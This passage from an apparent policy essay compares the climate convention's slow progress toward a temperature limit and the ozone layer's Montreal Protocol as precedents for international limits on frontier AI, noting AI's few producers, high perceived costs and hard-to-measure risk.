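That process was slow. Members adopted a limit of 2°C of warming only in 2010, 18 years after agreeing to avoid danger. The Paris Agreement lowered the aim to "well below" 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Scientists could estimate what each degree would do to crops and coastlines, but couldn't determine from science alone how much harm was too much. By 2024, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1992.

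In 1992 the US Senate approved the UN climate convention with little opposition. Five years later it voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Senators could consistently support the convention's aim and still reject such a treaty, because only the second vote was about economic cost and what rival countries would do.

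Even the temperature limit didn't bind countries tightly. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge, and the pledges together have never been enough to meet the limit. A numerical limit is useful because people can see when it isn't being met, but it doesn't settle how countries should share the burden of meeting it.

The ozone layer is a more encouraging comparison. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that destroy it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century, and later amendments phased them out. By then scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the danger was no longer only a forecast. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes turned out to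 be affordable, whereas almost every part of the economy ran on fossil fuels.

Frontier AI has few producers, as in the ozone case, but people think they would give up a lot by limiting it, as in the climate case. Its risk is also harder to measure than either, since governments can report carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes but have no comparable way to measure p(doom). The US–China channel doesn't yet require the regular reporting that made the climate convention useful before it had a limit. Waiting 18 years for a limit would also seem very long to anyone who shares Hubinger's fears about the next ten.
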